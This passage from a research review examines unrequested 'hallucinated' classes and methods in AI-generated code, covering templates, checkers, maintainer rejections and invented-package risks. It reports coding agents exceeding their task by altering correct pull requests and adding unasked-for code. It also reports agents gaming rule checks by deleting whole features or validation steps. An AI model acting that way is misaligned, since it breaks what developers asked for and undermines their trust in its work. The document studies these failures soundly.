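The program that merges the model's work into the skeleton accepts only methods and imports, so it would keep LibraryItem, Notifiable and the list `books` out of the library. The model could still add `renew` as a helper method. It could also add unrequested behaviour to a method in the design, or invent a rule in the first step, where it is prompted to work out missing details such as undefined constants.

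The same barrier also prevents useful additions. The library design omits the due date that `isOverdue` needs, so the templates would not create a field for it and the model could not add one. Someone would first have to add the attribute to the diagram. A system like this works only if the design already includes all the data that the methods need.

He and colleagues tested IECoreGen on 20 small systems with 4 to 11 classes, generating five programs per system with each of five open models. The table gives the estimated chance that a single program passes all its tests:

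| Model | Requirements only | With class diagram | With diagram and compiler repairs | IECoreGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 47% | 54% | 58% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50% | 57% | 64% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24% | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 45% | 54% | 57% |

IECoreGen beat the best alternative by 3 to 17 points, but the templates alone do not explain this. With DeepSeek, the rate fell from 75% to 32% without the method specifications, to 30% without the information about related classes, to 38% without repairs, and to 47% when the model saw the template code in full. All four results are lower than the 58% DeepSeek reached without templates, when it had only the requirements, the diagram and compiler repairs. A fixed skeleton prevents most added structure, but it improves correctness only if the model also gets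 good instructions for filling it in.

The researchers also sorted 145 errors in the programs that DeepSeek and Qwen wrote with IECoreGen. In 62 cases the code left out a requirement, and in 5 it contained logic that nobody had asked for. They found these errors by investigating failures, so the 5 exclude additions that caused no failure. They did not count unnecessary helper methods.

The skeleton has to constrain the code, not just give the model something to read. Calamo and colleagues had agents rebuild eight applications with newer technology, starting in one run from the Java code that the Merlin generator had produced from the design, and in the other from the design itself. With the inexpensive model Kimi K2.5 writing the code, the rebuilt programs passed 66% of their tests when the agents started from the generated code and 96% when they started from the design. Calamo and colleagues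 think the important elements got lost in the mass of generated code, which fits DeepSeek's drop to 47% with full template code. An agent adapted the tests separately for each run, so the two sets of tests were not identical.

Another way to restrict a model is constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens while the model writes. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example of how this can backfire. A model was about to call a function named `matrix_rank`, which was not allowed there. The filter let it write `matrix_` and then blocked `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. The most likely remaining choice was `matrix_power`, a different function that the model had originally given a probability of 0.20%. Something similar could happen with a design if a filter allowed `class Book extends` and then blocked every name outside the diagram. The model would then have to make Book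 a kind of Member or Loan. To prevent this, the filter would need to block `extends` itself.

### Sending back a checker's findings

A developer can let a model write code freely and then tell it which rules it broke. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested this on 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) in ten open-source projects. Wynter planted defects in 25 of the pull requests and left 5 correct. Many of the defects broke a project's own rules. In one type, a data-handling module imported code from the web layer, adding a relationship that the project forbids.

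Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times alone and five times with CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where a violation is and what the repair should achieve. Wynter's company develops CodeAssure. In the table, a repair counts only if the code also compiles and keeps the feature that the pull request added:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with all defects repaired, alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
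| Runs with all defects repaired, with checker | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| Runs that removed the new feature, alone | 13 of 125 | 31 of 125 | 44 of 125 |
| Runs that removed the new feature, with checker | 7 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 0 of 125 |
| Correct changes that the agent altered, alone | 16 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Correct changes that the agent altered, with checker | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

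The last two rows are the most relevant to unrequested code. When agents without the checker reviewed a correct change, they altered it in 66 of 75 runs, usually by editing 8 to 22 lines. In five of those runs, Fable deleted the feature. With the checker, the agents left the change as it was in all 75 runs.

The two groups had different instructions, though. The agents working alone were told to review the change and fix any problems, which implies that there are some. The agents with the checker were told to fix its findings, and it had none on the correct changes. Wynter acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the checker and the instruction. A third arrangement, in which GitHub Copilot reviewed each pull request and an agent acted on its comments, suggests that a narrower task is not enough. Haiku and Sonnet each altered the correct changes in 12 of 15 runs, because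 Copilot had given them comments to act on. The checker kept its agents from editing by reporting no findings when the change was correct. Wynter counted edits, not new classes or methods, so it is unknown how many additions this prevented.

The deletions show that agents asked to remove something may remove too much. The quickest way to get rid of a forbidden import is to delete the file that contains it. CodeAssure checks for such deletions and reports them as separate findings. When Wynter turned off that check, removals rose to 19 for Haiku, 29 for Sonnet and 17 for Fable. Even with it on, some agents satisfied a layering rule by deleting a validation step inside a Python file, which the check did not cover. A checker that reported only additions could similarly lead an agent to delete the designed Member class because it implements the invented Notifiable. Attempts to prune unneeded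 code also removed much that was wanted.

Agents may also treat a checker's report as complete. On one pull request, four calls to a function had become invalid, and CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku repaired all four in every run without the checker, but in four of its five runs with the checker it fixed only the reported call. An agent that relied this way on a checker with no rule about extra interfaces would leave Notifiable in place.

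CodeAssure's rules exist before the agent starts, whereas in *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) a language model writes the rules for each task. The model splits a requested feature into smaller requirements and plans a chain of code elements for each one, with evidence from the request and the repository for every link. It then turns the chain into structural checks that each element exists, that neighbouring elements have the planned relationship, and that data passes between them as planned. Other checks cover behaviour. The agent keeps working until every check passes or it runs out of turns.

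With CodeSpec, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed an average of 70.7% of the tests on 30 tasks that each needed about 800 lines of code. It passed 66.6% without the structural checks and 62.6% without any checks. With so few tasks, each average is uncertain by five or six points, so it is unclear how much the structural checks contributed. On a set of 200 tasks, CodeSpec averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.1% for the best alternative. On a set of 100 tasks, CodeSpec had the highest average, but a much simpler agent completely solved 24 tasks, compared with 17 for CodeSpec.

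Executable checks appear to work better than a written version of the same plan when the task is long. For requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the agent passed 71.8% of the tests with the checks and 43.8% with the written plan. For shorter requests, the two worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can overlook a passage of text during a long session, whereas a failed check keeps reappearing.

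CodeSpec's structural checks all test whether required elements are present, so they detect omissions (D \ G in the previous section's notation) but not additions (G \ D). They could even require an addition. If the model put Notifiable in its plan for the library, the checks would fail until the interface existed. The demand for evidence makes this less likely. Removing it lowered the average to 64.8%, but that average again measures test results, not unsupported classes.

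### What would happen to the four inventions

The library program's eight additions came from four decisions, and each measure would affect them differently:

| Measure | `LibraryItem` | `Notifiable` | `renew` | `books` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence "Members cannot renew loans" | No effect | No effect | Forbidden, if the model complies | No effect |
| TypeScript interfaces for the three classes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
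| IECoreGen's templates and merging | Blocked | Blocked | Possible as a helper method | Blocked |
| Checks that required elements exist | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| A checker with a list of permitted classes, relationships and methods | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |

The checker in the last row would combine the element-by-element comparison from the previous section with the feedback that CodeAssure's agents received. Since that comparison also flags useful helper classes, the agent would need a way to either justify an element or remove it. None of the experiments above tested such a checker.

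## Does hallucinated structure matter in real development?

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rarely cite unrequested structure when they reject an agent's code. This is some evidence that it does little harm, but few studies had a category for it, many rejections come without a reason, and some of the likely problems arise only after a project accepts the code. The harm also depends on the software. An extra class hardly matters in a weekend prototype, but in a regulated product someone may have to justify or remove it.

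### Errors that appear when the code runs

Developers often lose confidence in a model when it invents a method or a library. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that this worry is misplaced because anyone who runs the code gets an error immediately and can fix it or send it back to the model. Many agents run their own code and correct these errors without help. Invented facts in prose are harder to catch because the reader has to check them.

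This argument works for `dueDate.isPast()`, the invented call that stops the library program from compiling, but not for `Notifiable`, which compiles and runs. Willison uses "hallucination" only for false claims and references to code that doesn't exist. He considers other mistakes the real risk because the compiler doesn't catch them and well-presented code discourages close reading. Participants in Onagh and Nayebi's study who wrote no specification overestimated their programs' results by about 23 percentage points. Willison's remedy is to try the program out by hand, but this wouldn't reveal `Notifiable` either, since the program would do everything the tester expected.

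Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts Willison's ranking but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model that gets such easily checked things wrong will also make subtler mistakes, so developers are right to lose confidence. Neither post includes measurements. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether models that invent more methods also add more unrequested classes.

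An automotive case study shows how much running the code can help. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write a Python program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use a standard set of named vehicle signals, reading one to check the bonnet and setting another to stop the wipers.

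The researchers tried three prompts. The first was a single sentence, the second added a list of 20 signals, and the third also supplied a code skeleton with gaps to fill. They returned errors to the model for up to four rounds of repair. Each program started with a score of 1 and lost 0.2 for a compilation or runtime error and 0.1 for a wrong or misused signal. The table gives the first and last scores for the three largest models:

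| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| With signal list | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| With list and skeleton | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

The other seven models, all small, produced nothing usable.

Most of the errors were broken syntax, references to undefined things and misuse of the software library. With the one-sentence prompt, all three large models also invented vehicle signals. The list stopped this, but the models then confused two real signals with similar names. The remaining fault in Codex's last program was that the wipers kept moving with the bonnet open, which a test of the wipers can detect but a compiler cannot.

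This was one task with old models, and newer ones would probably do much better. The scoring also didn't deduct points for unrequested classes or methods, so the results cover missing and misused elements but not working additions.

### Are extras useful, and cheap to delete?

Another argument for not worrying is that extra code may be welcome, and a developer who doesn't want it can delete it. Some of it clearly is welcome. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* found that more than a third of the unneeded blocks it tested behaved like part of the developer's own fix. A library that has no renewals today might also add them later, and `renew` would already be written.

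Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, measured how often developers delete methods that agents have added. They studied 1,664 agent-written pull requests that 197 Python projects had merged, or accepted into their code. When opened, these pull requests added 12,343 methods. By the time of the merge, 323 of those methods (2.6%) were gone, not counting any that had been renamed or moved.

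Three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so nobody had deleted anything from them. In the 397 with revisions, 9.9% of the added methods disappeared.

The low overall figure could mean that nearly all the methods were worth having, or that reviewers missed the unnecessary ones or didn't think them worth a request for changes. Watanabe and colleagues did not record why developers deleted a method, and they note that the reason could be changed requirements or overlap with existing code. They counted only methods, not classes or interfaces, and only in accepted pull requests. The rate of hallucinated methods could therefore be higher or lower than 2.6%.

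Deleting an unnecessary method takes seconds, but someone first has to recognize that it is unnecessary. Watanabe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict deletions from 23 features of each method, such as its length and the number of words in its name. It found 82.5% of the methods that developers later deleted, but only 4.9% of the methods it flagged were deleted.

GPT-4o did far worse, finding only 2.6% of the deleted methods. In one case, it predicted that a method would survive because it had clear names and followed good practice, but the developers had deleted it. GPT-4o saw only the method's code, which can't show whether the rest of the program needs it. `LibraryItem` would look just as sound to a reader who hadn't seen the library design.

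Deletion is easy mainly for a developer who already understands the code. An agent can do it for little money, but it may remove code that is needed. When Wynter had three models review correct changes without a checker, the average cost was between 6 and 73 cents per change, but the most expensive model, Fable, sometimes deleted the new feature. Automatic pruning also left about 11% of patches failing their tests.

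By then, the extra code may already have wasted time. Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (August 2026) is one developer's account of how this can happen, though it doesn't show how often it does. The developer, Jochen Lillich, was building a website as a side project. After he had connected it to the streaming service Twitch, his coding agent suggested making the connection more resilient, and he approved the plan without understanding it.

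The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewed the result and judged it beyond repair. The second attempt produced a large amount of code and tests, including a way to recover if Twitch issued an access token but the website failed to store it. Lillich asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it. The answer was no, and he had lost about a day.

The agent attributed its over-building to its own use of distributed-systems language, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Some of the excess was already in the approved plan, which called for a durable ownership record and a "safe cleanup tombstone", so comparing the code with the plan might have revealed little wrong. Lillich concludes that he should understand what an agent intends to build before it writes any code.

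### Why maintainers turn agents' code down

If unrequested structure caused serious trouble in practice, maintainers would probably complain about it. The most careful study of their decisions is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed real issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the main analysis covered those that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told which patches came from a model.

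The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches already merged into their projects, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgement. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't properly resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
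- Breaks other code: the patch touches unrelated code and causes a failure there.
- Code quality: the patch is verbose, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

The researchers put undocumented rejections in a fourth category, and none of the four is specifically for unrequested structure. A maintainer who objected to an interface like `Notifiable` would probably have chosen code quality, and the objection would then look the same as a complaint about bad style. The researchers also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw one common kind of addition.

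The study may overstate the problem for current agents. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, the category most likely to include added structure.

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, looked at decisions that projects had made in the normal course of work. Of 33,596 pull requests by five agents, projects merged 71%. The researchers read 600 of the unmerged ones and gave each a main reason:

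| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

"Unwanted feature" is the closest of these to hallucinated structure. It accounts for 4% of the sample, or 7% of the pull requests that were still accessible and had received a meaningful review. But it also includes changes that were too large or out of date, and whole features that a project didn't want. A feature can be unwanted even if the agent built exactly what someone had requested. An extra class inside an otherwise welcome change might not be counted in this category, because a reviewer could just ask for its removal.

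Other studies found that reviewers often reject pull requests without giving a reason. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback. Among those with clear feedback, reviewers rejected only agents' work for excessive size. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 35.7% of 353 rejections to visible technical failures and leaves 33.1% unexplained.

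The most direct figure on added structure comes from a benchmark rather than from maintainers. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, two language models judged patches that were longer than the human solution and found over-engineering in about 10% of them. Their instructions defined over-engineering as unnecessary abstraction, such as new classes, functions or layers that the human solution didn't need. The models found scope creep in 50–65% of the patches, but this broader category includes reformatting and edits to unrelated files as well as unrequested features.

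The 10% could be too low as a measure of added structure, because the researchers removed all new files before the comparison. Java programmers usually put a class in its own file, and any class added that way would have been left out. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers told the judges to treat the human patch as the minimal, optimal solution. Any class missing from that patch would look unnecessary, even if the issue called for it.

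In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 65 people who use language models for design work. The most significant problem they reported was excessively long output, though the extra length may come from explanations rather than extra classes. Only 6% of the 1,130 people invited replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

### The cost of review

Every added method gives a reviewer more to read but appears to have little effect on whether a project accepts the change. Ehsani and colleagues compared the sizes of merged and unmerged pull requests. If one of each is picked at random, the probability that the unmerged one is larger is 17 percentage points higher than the probability that it is smaller.

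They also write that each additional changed line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their regression shows a much smaller effect. After accounting for failed checks and other factors, its coefficient of −0.0000028 per line implies that the odds drop by about 0.3% for every thousand lines. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another analysis in which, for every agent, larger changes were less likely to be merged and caused more friction in review. Larger changes also tend to involve harder tasks, so the extra code may not be the cause.

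Projects also spend effort on agents' work that they then reject. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of the agents' bug fixes in its data. The median size of a rejected fix ranged from 81 to 293 changed lines, depending on the reason for rejection and excluding cases where the agent produced no code. The median number of comments ranged from 1 to 4.5, similar to the 2 for merged fixes. However, comments are a poor measure of reading time, and none of these figures separates time spent on unrequested code from time spent on the rest.

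### After the merge

The best data on the problems unneeded code causes later is about testing. In the artificial-bug experiment from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. Most unneeded blocks change what the program does, so a bug in one can have real effects. For example, if `renew` extended a loan by 140 days instead of 14, no test of `isOverdue` would catch the bug.

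Other code may also come to depend on an added method. If another team builds a phone app for the library with a button for `renew`, and the library later forbids renewals, deleting the method will break the app. Watanabe and colleagues followed methods only until the merge, so their data can't show how often this happens. In their study, 97.4% of the methods agents added lasted until the merge.

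Some additions also enlarge the attack surface, which is all the ways an outsider can interact with a program. The `renew` method doesn't limit renewals or check who requests them, so if the library's website made it available, a borrower could keep a book forever. `LibraryItem` gives an attacker nothing to use because it contains no data or methods. Counting extra classes doesn't measure this risk, which depends on what each addition does and who can reach it.

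Additions also make a design less accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that differences between the intended design and the code can accumulate as a system grows. This architectural erosion makes maintenance harder. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites similar concerns about language models, including less visible design intent and weaker links between requirements and code. These warnings don't measure how much erosion models cause. Human teams also let designs go out of date, as the broken import rules in Ghimire and Damian's study show.

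Coding agents could make the problem worse because they treat existing code as a guide. Once `LibraryItem` is in the repository, an agent that has to add DVDs has a good reason to write `class Dvd extends LibraryItem`. This new relationship isn't hallucinated, because it follows the project's apparent convention, but the convention itself came from a hallucinated class. Removing `LibraryItem` then means changing two classes instead of one.

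### Invented packages are a different security problem

Much of the research on hallucination and security concerns packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download from public registries. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns the name can register it and upload malicious code, which anyone who follows the model's advice will then install.

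Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models. The models invented packages in all five programming languages the study covered, along with web domains and GitHub accounts that an attacker could claim. They did especially badly with plugins for services that automatically build and test software, where most of the plugins they recommended did not exist. Telling the models to verify that their packages existed and then rewrite the code halved the rate of invented packages.

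The danger also depends on how a language handles packages. Rust packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) explain in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that naming a crate in the source code doesn't download it unless it is also listed in a file called Cargo.toml. An invented name in the code alone therefore normally makes the build fail rather than installing malicious code. If the name is also in Cargo.toml and an attacker has registered it, the attacker's code can run during the build.

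Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,794 Rust tasks. Hallucination rates were similar across model families, sizes and settings. Common prompting remedies, such as supplying retrieved information or telling the model to refine its answer, did not effectively reduce these rates.

An invented package is an exception to Willison's argument. The import fails only until someone registers the name. If an attacker registers it, running the code installs their package without an obvious error. `Notifiable` doesn't carry this risk because it is defined inside the program, so an attacker has no outside name to claim. Comparing the classes with the design would find `Notifiable` but could miss an invented package, which can be exposed by looking up every package in a registry.

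### Prototypes, long-lived products and regulated systems

Extra structure usually does little harm in a prototype, because the developer is trying out an idea and may throw the code away within days. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points out that users sometimes give an agent a broad goal and let it explore, and at other times want a precise, local change. An unrequested `renew` button could be a useful suggestion to a user who is exploring, but a nuisance to one who wants a precise change. The risk is that a successful prototype becomes a product without anyone reviewing what it contains.

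Hallucinated structure can cause more work the longer a team maintains a product. Other code comes to depend on the added methods, new developers have to work out what they are for, and each change to the program has to keep them working. An interface that nobody uses can still be easy to remove after a year. Public methods and stored data are harder to remove, so they deserve the most attention in review.

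The strictest case is regulated software in which developers must trace every function to a requirement. There, `renew` is a problem even if it works, because it doesn't trace to any requirement. The team has to delete it or add a requirement for it, which involves more review and testing. Either is much easier before the product is approved than afterwards.

Traceability is a stricter requirement than having tests. The V-Model, a common way to organise the two, pairs each level of development with a kind of check. Acceptance tests check the requirements, system tests the system design, integration tests the architecture, and unit tests the individual modules. If an agent adds `renew` together with a unit test, the lowest level looks complete, but no requirement at the top level mentions renewals.

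In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure automatically whether work had a matching check, using 1,454 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests. For module code, a fixed rule looked for changed logic and a related test, so `renew` with its unit test would pass. A language model judged the other three levels. At every level, agents left work without a matching check less often than humans did, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points.

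That result is weak evidence of how well agents verify their work, because the tool failed its accuracy test. Dautovi and Wu required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time at each level, but it agreed only 4% to 60% of the time. The two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.154). If trained people disagree this much about whether a change has the right evidence behind it, a regulated team can't expect an automatic check to clear an agent's additions. Someone has to trace each one by hand, so every unrequested method adds more review work than it would in ordinary software.
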